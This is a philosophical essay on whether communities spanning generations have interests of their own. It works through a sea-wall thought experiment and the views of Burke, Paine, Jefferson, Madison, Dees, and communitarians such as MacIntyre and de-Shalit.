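# Whether communities that span generations have interests of their own

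## What it can mean for a community across generations to have an interest

Nations, peoples, religious bodies and humanity as a whole outlast all their members. A transgenerational community is one that people take to include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. People ordinarily speak of such communities as having interests. They say that a treaty serves the nation, that a famine sets a people back, or that extinction would be a loss for humanity. Often they mean only the people alive at the time. But some projects that people undertake in a nation's name take longer than a lifetime, and any benefits go to people whom the founders will never meet. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. *A Partnership for the Ages* (Dees 2023) defends a modern form of this idea. The question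 is whether such a community can have interests that no single generation in it holds, and the answer depends a good deal on how one interprets the question.

### A wall that takes five generations

Suppose a town on a low coast builds a sea wall that takes five generations to complete and keeps out no water until it is finished. Each of the first four generations gives up labour and money and gets no protection in return, a net loss of 1 in some common unit of well-being. The fifth finishes the wall and gains 10 after subtracting its own effort. The total is −4 + 10 = +6. Only the fifth generation benefits, and it cannot start the work, because by the time its members are old enough to build, the earlier generations have either built their stretches or not.

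Here, a generation means the people who at a given time can take part in decisions that will affect the young and the unborn. People who can no longer take part belong to past generations, and those who cannot yet do so belong to future ones. Unlike a birth cohort, a generation in this sense includes both a grandmother and her adult grandson if they vote in the same election, but not yet a child of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power, in which people now alive can set back the interests of those who will live much later, who cannot make the living better or worse off in return. The town's founders can leave the fifth generation without a wall, but the fifth generation cannot compensate them for building one. Some theorists speak instead of indirect reciprocity, in which those who give first need not be among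 those who eventually receive.

The claim that the town has an interest in the wall that no single generation holds could mean that no generation can secure the wall alone, that none gains from it on balance, or that none cares about it. The example shows only the first, which it stipulates. The fifth generation does gain from the wall, by 10, which is more than the whole project yields. And we can't infer from the costs and gains whether any generation cared about the wall, since the first builders may have been forced to haul stone or may have done it for their great-great-grandchildren.

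Whether the first four generations lose at all depends on what counts as a benefit to them. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes and argues that when a team wins, every runner on it shares in the achievement, including those who died long before the finish. If sharing in an achievement in this way makes a life go better, then the sum above omits a benefit, and the founders' balance is higher than −1.

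### Two senses of "interest"

In the welfare sense, an interest is something that makes its holder better off when it is met and worse off when it is not. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses this sense in a definition of rights quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*. He treats a person's interest as an aspect of that person's well-being. In the concern sense, an interest is something a person values and organises desires, hopes and plans around, whether or not it benefits that person. The University of Notre Dame's *Janna Thompson’s “Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity”* reprints passages in which Thompson, a philosopher, uses this second sense, describing an interest as "a valued object, activity or state of affairs" that gives a cluster of desires and intentions their point.

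Each can occur without the other. An infant in the fifth generation has a welfare interest in the wall and has never given it a thought. A mason in the second generation may plan her working life around the wall and die with three-fifths of it unbuilt; whether its completion a century later does her any good is a further matter. Dees runs into the same difficulty with people now alive. One can look to the interests they claim to have, to those their actions reveal, or to what objectively promotes their well-being, and the three need not agree. (He settles for well-being, and grants that it is no trivial assumption that a whole generation has such a thing.)

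An argument that uses the one word for both can go wrong quite easily:

1. Every generation of the town has an interest in the wall's completion, since every generation values it and plans around it.
2. Whoever has an interest in something is better off when that interest is met.
3. So the wall's completion makes every generation better off, the first four included.

The first premise is about concern, while the second is true by definition only of welfare. Some theories of well-being would connect the two. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, defines the simple desire-satisfaction theory as the view that a subject's well-being rises to the extent that what the subject desires comes to be the case. Someone who accepts that theory, and also accepts that events after a person's death can affect her welfare, can draw the conclusion. A hedonist, who holds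 that only pleasures and pains affect welfare, would say that the wall benefited the mason only while she was alive, through the pleasure of working on it and looking forward to it. Anyone who draws the conclusion therefore needs to defend the theory of well-being behind it.

The same move from aims to interests can be made about a community as about a person. Suppose the town's charter commits it to finishing the wall. The town then has an aim, and it is easy to conclude that finishing is good for the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights argues similarly that because a football club's stated aim is to beat its rivals, the club has an interest in fielding its strongest team, even if that means dropping one of its members. That may be right about clubs, but it assumes that a group is better off when it achieves its aims.

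One of Thompson's cases involves both senses of "interest". Past generations of a city have spent money and effort on preserving its historic buildings, which they regard as an inheritance for later generations. The present generation would rather have housing and shopping malls, and demolishes them. The past generations' interest was a concern for the buildings. The interest Thompson attributes to later generations is closer to welfare. She says they have lost the opportunity to value and maintain a heritage, and if heritage is of value to individuals, she counts this as a harm to them even though they may never feel the loss. Evidence of how much past generations cared about the buildings would not establish that later generations are worse off without them.

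### Five readings of the claim

Dees writes that a partnership promotes the interests of its parties taken one by one and also considered as a whole. The phrase "as a whole" is ambiguous, and a similar ambiguity appears in writing about animals. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) distinguishes supporting a species' survival and functioning from promoting the total welfare of its members. It then defends a third option, on which the group's well-being is what benefits the individuals considered as part of the species and taken together. The claim that a human community spanning generations has interests as a whole could mean at least five things.

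The simplest reading is that the community's interest is the sum of its members' interests over time. The town then has an interest in the wall because the sum, +6, is greater than zero. This reading requires no entity over and above the townspeople, but it assumes that gains and losses can be compared between people who live centuries apart, and that adding them is the right way to combine them. Neither assumption is obvious. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, reports the philosopher Ben Bradley's objection that if a group's well-being is the sum of its members', a large enough crowd of people who are barely well off does better than a billion people who are extremely well off. Similarly, if the wall allowed the town to grow, the sum could rise merely because there were more people to count. Using the average instead avoids this problem but raises others.

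The sum also depends on how much weight later people's well-being gets. Whether to discount it at all is in dispute, and in the town's case a small discount is enough to change the result. Let *d* be the weight of a unit of well-being one generation ahead, seen from the first generation. The project is then worth 10*d*⁴ − (1 + *d* + *d*² + *d*³), which falls to zero when *d* is about 0.71. If a generation lasts thirty years, that is an annual discount rate of a little over 1.1 per cent.

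The figure of 10 also depends on the assumption that the same people would make up the fifth generation with or without the wall. They very likely would not, because a building project that occupies a town for a century must affect who meets whom and when they have children. The European Commission found that its student exchange programme, Erasmus, may have led to more than a million births, a finding cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice. A policy that changes who is born may leave no future individual worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Anyone who says that the wall benefits the fifth generation has to answer it, for instance by comparing how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be.

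On the sum reading, something can be in a community's interest only if at least one generation gains on balance, since otherwise the undiscounted sum could not be positive. The community can still have an interest that no generation can secure alone.

Alternatively, the community's interest may consist of individuals' concerns that reach past their own lives. Thompson calls these lifetime-transcending interests, meaning a person's interests in events or things that lie before her birth or may lie after her death. Here the town's interest in the wall is the hope of the mason, her predecessors and her successors that someone will finish it. This requires that people actually have such concerns, and that the concerns of different generations converge on the same object closely enough to amount to something common. For a lapse in the work to count against anyone, it must also matter that a concern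 goes unmet after its holder dies, either because people can be harmed by events after their death (posthumous harm) or for some other reason. On this reading, several generations hold the interest, so it would be odd to say that none does.

Another possibility is that the interest is in goods that people can enjoy only together. Denise Réaume, a legal theorist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights discusses, calls a good participatory when one person's enjoyment of it depends on others' enjoying it too. Friendship, a team game and a convivial party are participatory goods. Clean air is not, because it is no worse for me if you get nothing from it. The sea wall is like clean air, because a dry cellar is good for one household whatever happens next door. The town's dialect or its festivals would be better candidates. This reading requires that people who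 are never alive at the same time can share such goods, which is easier to believe of a language than of a party. It does not require the community to be a subject with a good of its own. According to the same entry, we should not infer that it is one even from a necessarily collective good, because the interests at stake can be understood as those of the individuals who enjoy it.

The claim can also be taken at face value, to mean that the community itself has the interest. On this reading, the town would be better off with the wall, and that fact would not reduce to facts about how well its people fare. This requires the town to remain the same thing while its membership turns over completely. People do think of nations this way, for example when they credit a nation with a historic title to territory, and they continued to think of Poland this way through long periods when it had no independence.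 The community must also be the kind of thing that can fare well or badly. Dees holds that society has a purpose of its own, its continued existence, but having a purpose is not enough for having a welfare interest. Many philosophers believe that only beings capable of conscious experience have welfare at all. Takahashi argues against them on behalf of organised groups with some mechanism for making decisions, such as states and firms, and stays neutral about groups without one. That argument would cover a town with a council. It might not cover a scattered people, nor might it cover humanity, which has no council. If this reading is true, though, a community could have an interest in a good even if no generation could secure it, gained from it or cared about it.

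Finally, the completed wall might be good without being good for anybody. It would then have impersonal value, which makes an outcome better without making it better for any person or group. Scientific knowledge is a better example than a sea wall. Knutzen thinks a unified theory of the physical forces would be worth reaching even if scientific progress made future people no better off. This reading requires that impersonal value exists, which people who think only welfare matters deny. It avoids the non-identity problem, since nobody in particular has to be better off. But it no longer treats the interest as belonging to anyone, so "the community's interest" becomes a loose way of saying that the outcome would be good. Knutzen is open about this in his own use of "humanity's business". When an anonymous reviewer asked whose business is unfinished, he replied that the phrase is a placeholder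 for all human business of the right kind, whatever that may be.

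## Burke's partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn

Burke describes the partnership in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, an attack on the Revolution published in November 1790. He grants that society is a contract but denies that it resembles a partnership in pepper, coffee or tobacco, which traders enter for a small temporary gain and dissolve when they like. He writes that society is a partnership in all science, all art, every virtue and all perfection.

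### From shared ends to shared membership

Burke's reasoning can be laid out in five steps:

1. Society is a partnership whose ends are science, art, virtue and perfection.
2. Even many generations cannot attain these ends.
3. A partnership includes everyone whose work its ends require.
4. So society is a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn.
5. The living may not dissolve such a partnership at will.

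Burke's fourth step depends on the third, which he does not state and which looks false as it stands. Suppose two villages each keep tide records for a century, neither knowing about the other, and an engineer later needs both sets to design a sea wall. The record-keepers' work served the same end, but it would be odd to call them partners. Partners usually know of the undertaking and regard it as theirs. The mason in the second generation of the wall-building town meets that condition, since she built her stretch expecting others to continue the wall. The unborn do not meet it yet, and some never will. With this condition added, Burke's partnership might include most astronomers and exclude many people who merely live in the same country.

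The second step is also ambiguous. A sea wall can be finished, but perfection may be something that nobody ever reaches, however many generations work at it. Burke could say instead that each generation gets further than it would have alone. That is harder to believe of virtue than of science, since a person can be honest within one lifetime and her honesty dies with her. What Burke actually says about virtue is that without civil society people could not come near the perfection their nature is capable of, and that God therefore willed the state as a means to it. This is the perfection of individual people, who need a long-lasting community to reach it. Their need gives them an interest in the community, but it doesn't show that the community has an interest of its own.

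### From membership to obligation

Business partners owe each other what they have agreed to, but the unborn have agreed to nothing. Burke derives the obligation from a divine order instead. He describes the contract of each particular state as a clause in "the great primaeval contract of eternal society", which connects the visible world with an invisible one. People must submit to this contract as law whether they wish to or not, and only a necessity that leaves no room for deliberation can excuse them for breaking up their state. The obligation in step five therefore doesn't depend on the first four steps, and it would bind even a generation that had no partners. A reader who rejects the theology needs another source for the obligation.

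The same book contains an argument that needs no theology. Burke warns that people who destroy the fabric of their society at will teach their successors to respect the new arrangements as little as they respected the old ones. No generation could then link with another, and people would be little better than "the flies of summer". The living may already care whether anyone will keep up what they have made, and the argument appeals to that concern. Its force depends on whether successors copy such examples, and it gives a generation that doesn't mind if its work disappears no reason to preserve what it inherited.

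Neither argument rules out reform. Burke accepts changes needed to address a serious grievance, but he compares reform to repairing a building and wants the repair to match the building's style as closely as possible.

### An entailed estate and a nation extended in time

Burke also compares a constitution to landed property. He writes that from Magna Carta to the Declaration of Right, the English claimed their liberties as "an entailed inheritance derived to us from our forefathers". The holder of an entailed estate can live on it and take its income, but he cannot sell it or choose who inherits it, because it must pass to the next heir in line. The comparison gives the unborn a strong position, since an heir has a claim before he is born. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever first settled the terms, so a holder may have to keep a worthless field even if he and all his heirs would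 be better off selling it. Although people often created entails for the sake of a family, an entail requires only a succession of individual heirs.

In 1782 Burke drafted a speech opposing a motion by William Pitt the Younger for an inquiry into how the House of Commons represented the country. Some nearly empty boroughs sent two members each, while populous new towns elected nobody. Burke never delivered the speech, and his literary executors published it after his death. *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* describes a nation as more than the people in one place at one moment; it is "an idea of continuity, which extends in time as well as in numbers". Burke sees a constitution that has lasted as the choice of many generations, and he trusts that choice more than any made in a single day. He writes that the individual is foolish, and so is a multitude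 that acts without deliberating, but that the species is wise when it has time.

Burke's appeal to past generations is mostly an argument about evidence. If people have flourished under an institution for five hundred years, that is some reason to expect that the living will too. On this argument, the living should consult the past for their own sake, whatever the dead may have wanted. But an institution can also last because the people it harms are too weak to change it. Burke's answer is to look at results, and he asks whether Warwick, which had members of parliament, was any richer, happier or freer than Birmingham, which had none.

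In the speech, Burke defines the expedient as what is good for the community and good for every individual in it. If "every individual" includes the dead and the unborn, the town's sea wall is not expedient unless sharing in the achievement makes up for what the first four generations lose by it. Burke gives no rule for cases where the community's good conflicts with an individual's.

### Paine's two nonentities

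The most popular reply to Burke was the pamphleteer Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791). In it, Paine attacks Burke's use of Parliament's declarations after the revolution of 1688, not the partnership passage. Those declarations submitted the people then living and their posterity to William and Mary "for ever", and Burke took them to show that the English had no right to choose their governors. Paine accepts that the Parliament could bind the people it represented, but he argues that no generation owns the generations that follow it. He calls the dead and the unborn "two nonentities", one already out of existence and the other not yet in it, who can never meet. He asks what obligation could exist between them, and what rule could let one control the other to the end of time.

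Paine explains that old laws remain in force because the living could repeal them and have not done so, which passes for consent. If lawmakers declare a law beyond repeal, such consent is impossible, so Paine concludes that the law is void.

All of this concerns authority, but the dead might have interests that the living should take into account even if they have no right to command the living. Paine rejects this too, because he holds that a person's wants cease when he does, but that is a separate claim, and philosophers still dispute whether the dead can be harmed. His position on the unborn is harder to make consistent. He says that the Parliament of 1688 usurped power over the unborn, as James II did over the living. But nobody can usurp power over people who have no claims, so Paine's argument requires future people to have at least an interest in governing themselves. Dees thinks that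 he should concede this.

The picture of two parties who never meet also leaves out the generations between them. Each generation of the town lives for a time alongside the next, even though the first never meets the fifth.

Burke thought it beneath him to reply to Paine directly. The *Editor's Foreword* to a modern edition of *Reflections* reports that his sequel, *An Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs*, quotes several pages of Paine's book without naming it and treats them as typical of the views of British sympathisers with the Revolution.

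### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson had worked out a more exact version of the case for the living before either book appeared. On 6 September 1789, while he was the American minister in France, he wrote to James Madison, then a member of the first Congress. In that letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he takes it as self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce without damaging it. The historian Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that the idea was already a commonplace, but Jefferson tried to derive a number from it.

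Jefferson begins with a single landowner. If a man could by natural right bind his land to pay his debts after his death, he could use up several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs do often have to pay such debts, but Jefferson attributes this to their society, which takes back the land at each death and may attach conditions when it passes the land on. He then extends the principle to a whole generation, since "the rights of the whole can be no more than the sum" of individuals' rights. No larger society stands above two successive generations to attach such conditions, so he concludes that by the law of nature they relate to each other as independent nations do.

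To find out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagines that everybody is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real populations change daily, so he turns to a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which records the ages at which 23,994 people died. He supposes a society where that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table, so its size stays constant.

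| Jefferson's model society | Figure |
|---|---|
| Births each year | 23,994 |
| People of all ages | 617,703 |
| People who turn 21 each year | 10,675 |
| People over 21 | 348,417 |
| Time until half of all those now alive are dead | 24 years 8 months |
| Time until half of those now over 21 are dead | 18 years 8 months |

(Some editions print 18,675 for the people who turn 21 each year, where another copy of Jefferson's letter has 10,675. The larger number can't be right. In a population of constant size no age group is larger than the one below it, so there would have to be at least 392,175 people under 21, and the other figures leave room for only 269,286.)

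Jefferson rounds the last line of the table up to 19 years. The term is much shorter than 34 years because the adults alive on any given day include the old as well as the newly grown. When half of the original 348,417 have died, people who have since come of age make up half of the adult population, and from that point the generation that contracted the debt is a minority. In a growing population this would happen sooner. Nineteen years is also too long if majority support is what matters. If 60 per cent of adults favoured a law, its surviving supporters would fall below half of all living adults once a sixth of the original adults had died.

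Jefferson applies the limit to constitutions and ordinary laws as well as debts. He argues that the power to repeal what a generation dislikes is not enough, because unequal representation, factions and bribery often prevent a majority from getting its way. He concludes that a law that lapses unless people renew it is safer than one that lasts until they repeal it.

One of Jefferson's examples shows why he thought debts so dangerous. He supposes that Louis XV's generation borrowed from Genoa to spend on eating and drinking, on condition that the French pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. That rate is what annual interest of 5 per cent becomes if it is left to compound for 19 years (5 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 12.6), so the lenders lose nothing by waiting, and the borrowers' successors make all the payments. Jefferson says that the successors owe nothing, and it is hard to disagree.

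Jefferson's principle still restrains the living for the sake of the unborn. Each generation must receive the earth free of its predecessors' debts, and the holder of a usufruct may use the property but not ruin it. Burke's entail also protects later holders, but on terms that the dead have set. Jefferson asks whether a nation may change how entailed land is inherited, and his principle implies that it may.

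### Madison's charge for improvements

The Genoese loan bought nothing that lasted, but in his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison considers what the living owe when the dead do leave something behind. He argues that if nature gives the earth to the living, it does so only in the earth's natural state. The improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living who take the ...". Some debts also benefit the unborn, such as those a nation takes on to repel a conquest that would harm many generations. Madison thought that the existing debt of the United States was perhaps mainly for the benefit of posterity. For such debts, Jefferson's limit of 19 years might be too short. Madison proposes instead that the living should not owe more than the dead have advanced to them, though he admits that few national debts would meet even this condition.

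The two rules give different results for the sea wall. Suppose the units are sums of money, and each of the first four generations borrows its 1 from a neighbouring town and leaves the fifth to repay. Without interest, the fifth generation owes 4 and gains 10, so Madison's rule makes the debt binding. Under Jefferson's rule, every loan becomes void after 19 years. Lenders would know this and refuse to lend, so the founders would have to pay for the wall themselves or do without it. But at 5 per cent interest, with generations of thirty years, the four loans would grow to more than 450. Madison's rule allows the scheme only if the interest rate stays below about 1.1 per cent, which is also the discount rate at which the project ceased to be worth starting, because both calculations balance the same sums.

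One objection to Madison's charge is that people don't usually owe anything for benefits they never asked for. If a stranger paints my fence while I am away, I don't owe him his fee. The fifth generation likewise had no chance to refuse the wall. Madison would presumably reply that people who live under established laws without dissenting tacitly assent to them. He points out that majority rule itself depends on tacit assent, because nature does not make a majority's decision binding on a minority, and someone who comes of age in a society never voted for majority rule. If tacit assent counts for nothing, each new adult could ignore every earlier vote. Jefferson's calculation also relies on majority rule, so he cannot easily reject tacit assent altogether.

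The exchange still has a place in American constitutional argument. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video by the law professor Ilan Wurman, counts the Constitution among the improvements for which the living are in debt. Madison is more cautious in his letter. He applies this idea of obligation to laws that contain binding commitments, such as public debts. He objects to letting constitutions expire on practical grounds, because frequent revision would breed factions, weaken the respect that comes with age and risk a period without government.

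### Dees's version of the partnership

Dees keeps Burke's framework but drops his deference to tradition. He treats the partnership as a useful way of organising obligations between generations, without claiming that it is their ultimate source, and starts from what each party would want from it. The living have an interest in what happens now and in the near future. Later generations have an interest in inheriting a world in which they can flourish, with working institutions and enough stability for long projects. Earlier generations have an interest in their legacy, and so in having successors who carry on what they valued. Dees acknowledges that his account assumes, among other things, that the non-identity problem has some solution and that people can have interests beyond their own lifespans.

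He replaces Burke's divine law with reciprocity, by which he means a form of moral consistency. No generation should impose on another an obligation that it would not fulfil itself. Later people therefore don't have to be able to repay earlier ones. If we expect our predecessors to have left us a decent world where they could, we must do the same for our successors. The sacrifices need not be equal. The generation that fought the Second World War gave up far more than the next one did, and consistency requires only that its successors be willing to do as much if a similar threat arises.

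Unlike a duty to repay, this principle covers the town's first generation, for whom nobody had built anything. But a generation that expects nothing from its predecessors and does nothing for its successors also satisfies it. If all five generations took that attitude, there would be no wall. The principle binds only people who make demands of the past, for example by blaming earlier generations for their use of fossil fuels. To bind anyone else, Dees would need to show that later people are entitled to a decent inheritance whether or not they would provide one themselves.

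Dees thinks the living have weaker obligations to the dead. They should give some weight to a morally sound tradition and abandon it only after careful thought, but they need not follow it. They don't have to give any weight to a tradition that serves a bad end. Dees had an ancestor in the Confederate cavalry, and he says he has no reason to carry on any tradition that ancestor might have passed down. He adds that a practice only one generation old is not yet a tradition. A generation that throws out what it inherited therefore can't count on its successors to keep the replacements, which is close to Burke's warning about the flies of summer.

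### Whose interest is it that the partnership should last?

Dees thinks that society is more like a marriage than a joint medical practice, which the doctors will close once it stops serving their purposes. Husband and wife want companionship, economic stability and perhaps children, but they also want the marriage itself to last, because each can take on long and risky projects if they know the other will support them. Likewise, one of a society's goals is to continue.

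In the marriage, the interest in continuing plainly belongs to the two partners, and we don't need to suppose that the marriage has a welfare of its own. If both partners would be better off apart and neither still wanted to stay, a divorce would damage no interest. The comparison therefore doesn't support Dees's claim that society has a purpose of its own. Suppose that the wall-building town could merge with the town across the river, that its living and future people would do at least as well afterwards, and that none of its dead had cared whether it stayed separate. Something would be lost in the merger only if the interest in continuing belonged to the town rather than to the partners. Dees says that the obligations of the partnership have authority only because they generally advance the interests of each party and of all of them together, which suggests that he should accept that nothing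 would be lost.

A society also differs from a marriage in that no generation is there for the whole of its life, while husband and wife are both there for the whole of their marriage. Each generation may care only about its own time and that of its grandchildren. In that case, perhaps nobody has an interest in the society lasting a thousand years, but at every moment in those years some people would have an interest in it lasting two more generations. These shorter interests could give each generation a reason to keep the society going, even if nobody, including the society itself, had an interest in it lasting the full thousand years.

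### From the nation to humanity

Burke and Dees are both concerned with nations. Dees says that we do not think of the world as a partnership, "at least not yet". But the ends of Burke's partnership, such as science, have little to do with national borders. Astronomers use observations that people in other countries made centuries ago. If shared ends make people partners, those observers have a better claim to be the astronomers' partners in science than most of the astronomers' compatriots do. Burke does make each state's contract part of a larger one, but the larger society he has in mind is a moral order under God rather than the human species.

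In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies Burke's passage to humanity as a whole. Our ancestors began projects too large for any one generation, such as ending war and understanding the universe, and Ord argues that we would fail them as well as our descendants if a catastrophe destroyed humanity's future. Because we can help later generations much more easily than earlier ones, he suggests that the duties of the partnership may all run forward in time, so that each generation would repay its predecessors by helping its successors.

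Some of the earlier arguments apply fairly well to humanity. Madison's charge falls on whoever benefits, and people benefit from medicines and crops that foreigners developed long ago. Dees's consistency principle contains no reference to nations. Humanity also has no neighbour to merge with, so if it ended, only some other kind of being could continue its projects. But humanity lacks the shared memory and sense of being one people that, for Dees, hold a nation together over time.

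Paying a debt forward also needs explanation, since a debtor cannot ordinarily settle with one person by giving money to another unless the creditor wanted that. The mason wanted her successors to finish the wall, and if the living can repay her at all, finishing it is a natural way to do so. But many of the dead whose labour we live on had no such wish. If the wall's first builders hauled stone only because someone forced them to, it is hard to see how completing it would repay them.

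## Communitarian and ancestral accounts of community across generations

Jefferson and Paine treat a generation as a set of individuals who have their rights and wants before they consider what their predecessors left them. Communitarians, a loose group of political philosophers who became prominent in the 1980s, disagree. They think people get many of their aims, and much of their sense of who they are, from communities that existed before them. If they are right, someone working out what is good for her may have to consider the good of a community that began before her birth and may outlast her.

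### From who I am to what is good for me

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A community partly makes its members who they are.
2. The community has a past and, with luck, a future.
3. What is good for a person depends on who she is.
4. So what is good for her includes the good of a community that extends beyond her life.

MacIntyre (1981) argues in *After Virtue* that everyone has social roles, as somebody's son or daughter, a citizen of some city, and a member of some profession or people. He thinks that what is good for a person has to be good for someone in those roles, and that the roles come with debts, expectations and obligations from the past.

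Michael Sandel, in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), distinguishes three ways of understanding community. People in an instrumental community cooperate only for private ends. In a sentimental community, they also care about each other and value cooperating. In both, people's identities are formed before they join. In a constitutive community, membership is part of their identity, and they discover the attachment instead of choosing it. Sandel writes that a person of character knows that "I move in a history I neither summon nor command", and that this history makes some aims more fitting for him than others.

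The communitarian argument is weakest in its step from identity to welfare. A community can make people who they are by giving them a language, habits and a temperament, or by giving them ends that they still hold. Suppose the mason's daughter grows up in the wall-building town, learns patience and a local accent there, and leaves at twenty because she can't stand the place. The town made her much of what she is, but it doesn't follow that she is better off if it flourishes three centuries later. MacIntyre points out that rebelling against an identity is one way of expressing it. That may be true of her, but a rebel might still be better off if the customs she rebelled against died out. Sandel's version applies only to people who reflect on their attachments and find that the community's ends are still their own, and for them it is more plausible.

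Even where the argument succeeds, the interest belongs to individuals in every generation whose members have such attachments. The University of Notre Dame's extracts from Thompson describe a second communitarian idea, that members share a common good which defines their obligations to one another. A language, as a participatory good, could be a common good of this kind. Thompson herself, however, starts from individuals' lifetime-transcending interests.

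### Inherited debts

MacIntyre's examples are mostly about old wrongs. An American says he never owned a slave, an Englishman says he never harmed Ireland, and a young German thinks that because he was born after 1945, Nazi crimes have no bearing on how he relates to Jews today. MacIntyre thinks all three treat the self as detachable from its history. He is equally critical of Americans who accept responsibility for slavery only in proportion to how much they have benefited from it. Their calculation is close to Madison's charge for improvements, and MacIntyre objects that it takes no account of their being American.

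Butt (2006) reports in *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice* that most liberal theorists reject this view because it makes people responsible by definition, whatever they have chosen. Butt argues for similar debts on different grounds. Suppose the rulers of one nation took a treasure from another two hundred years ago and hid it. Someone finds it this year, and the first nation's government refuses to give it back. Nobody alive committed the theft, but the refusal is a new injustice, and living people are responsible for it. A year later perhaps 95 per cent of the adults are the same, so the nation can't blame the refusal on an earlier generation. Those who have become adults since then took no part in the refusal, but they will do wrong themselves if they help to keep the treasure.

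Butt's argument requires only that generations overlap and that nations can act collectively, and for stolen property it seems to me better than MacIntyre's. But it applies to fewer cases. It doesn't explain why a young German who owes nobody unpaid compensation may still have reason to take care over how he speaks about the past to a Jewish neighbour. It also doesn't explain why anyone should continue a project, such as an unfinished wall, when no stolen property is involved.

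Some writers argue for continuing a project by appealing to what earlier people gave up for it. Thompson (1999), in *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity*, quotes the political theorist David Miller, who says that people born into a nation inherit an obligation to continue the work because their forebears "toiled and spilt their blood" for it. She also cites Annette Baier, who thinks that if people fail to pass on public goods, they wrong their descendants and fail to carry out their forebears' intentions. But forebears can intend things that their successors have good reason to reject, and MacIntyre's idea of tradition allows for that.

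MacIntyre calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", and part of the argument concerns the goods the tradition exists to pursue. Doctors in a hospital carry on the tradition of medicine partly by disputing what good medicine is. MacIntyre thinks that Burke wrongly opposed tradition to reason and stability to conflict, and that a tradition that has become Burkean is dying or already dead. Suppose the town's fourth generation argues that the sea will rise too far and that everyone should move uphill. They could be carrying on the town's tradition while abandoning its wall. If that is right, we can't infer the town's interest from its founders' plans. Its generations may need to share no more than an interest in being able to continue the argument, which requires people, records and somewhere to meet.

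### De-Shalit's transgenerational community

In *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), the Israeli political theorist Avner de-Shalit applies communitarianism to future generations. He argues that anyone who thinks that a community of contemporaries is part of her identity, and that membership brings obligations, should accept that the community and the obligations extend to people not yet born. He doesn't try to persuade those who reject the idea of community altogether.

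The obvious difficulty is that we never deal with people six generations ahead. The philosopher Norman Care argued that no loyalty can develop between us and them because we cannot reciprocate. De-Shalit answers that environmental writers express remorse about what we are doing to future people, and that science fiction shows our interest in them. He also points to customs such as baptism, circumcision, university matriculation, the opening of parliaments and memorial days for soldiers who died before most of the mourners were born. These customs show that people identify with communities that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

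The customs are better evidence that a community extends into the past than that it extends into the future, because a couple can baptise a child out of attachment to their grandparents without thinking about Christians centuries from now. Fascination is weaker evidence still, because people can be fascinated by a community they don't belong to, as in de-Shalit's own example of the West's fascination with Tibetans. He concedes that behaviour of this kind might reflect only subjective feelings.

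He therefore uses two tests of membership, cultural interaction and moral similarity. People can interact culturally without meeting. A novelist responds to dead writers, and later readers will respond to her. Moral similarity means that people share enough background values to argue about the same questions, even if they disagree on the answers. Both are matters of degree and tend to decline with time as languages change, books go unread and values drift.

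This decline explains why de-Shalit thinks that obligations weaken with distance. He thinks we owe the next few generations both restraint and goods, including some that are not essential. Our positive duties to very remote people "fade away", but we still have a strong negative duty not to cause them enormous harm, and to relieve distress that we can foresee. That duty does not come from community. He compares it to what many Westerners felt towards starving people in Somalia, with whom they shared no communal ties. Building the town's sea wall would fall among the positive duties, since it gives the fifth generation something. Burying leaky barrels of poison under the beach would violate the negative duty, however distant the victims.

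De-Shalit's second, more practical reason is that people told to share coal with others six or twelve generations ahead will at least listen, but will find it ridiculous to share coal with someone in the year 3993. This shows only what people are willing to accept, and he grants that what they think is not always right. The reaction may also be specific to coal, which, unlike a library or a proof in geometry, runs out if enough people share it.

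Curran (2024), in *What we owe each other*, objects that it is difficult to tell how far into the future such a community reaches. A vague boundary isn't a serious fault in itself, but it creates a problem for the idea of a single community with a single long-term interest. Suppose each generation shares enough culture and values to form a community only with the four generations before it and the four after it. Generation 1 then belongs with generation 5, and 5 with 9, but 1 does not belong with 9. There are many overlapping communities but none that includes every generation, so no community of this kind would have a thousand-year interest.

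The theory also seems to let a generation reduce what it owes its distant successors by making them less like itself, for example by no longer teaching its literature and history. De-Shalit could reply that this wrongs the next generation by depriving it of a culture. That reply is good as long as the next generation would have wanted the culture.

De-Shalit (1992), in *Community and the Rights of Future Generations*, accepts that future people have rights but thinks the hard question is how to balance their claims against those of the living. He argues that this question is about welfare rights, which make sense only within a community whose members provide for each other. Vernon (2009), in *Intergenerational Rights?*, sees advantages in an approach based on rights over one based on community. One advantage is that a right would protect a future person whether or not her values resembled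 ours.

Another question is why membership should have moral force. Von Negenborn (2024), in *Sentiments and Posterity*, thinks that community across time helps with two practical problems. The values of present members give some evidence of what later members will want, and people care more readily about successors in their own community than about a future generation in the abstract. But he complains that earlier writers took the moral force of such communities for granted, and that a theory of justice which relies on membership can slide into "undue particularism". His own solution borrows from Adam Smith, who thought a sentiment appropriate if an impartial spectator would share it. The spectator need not belong to the community. If the spectator's sympathy justifies an obligation, communal feeling helps explain why people act on it but does not by itself justify it.

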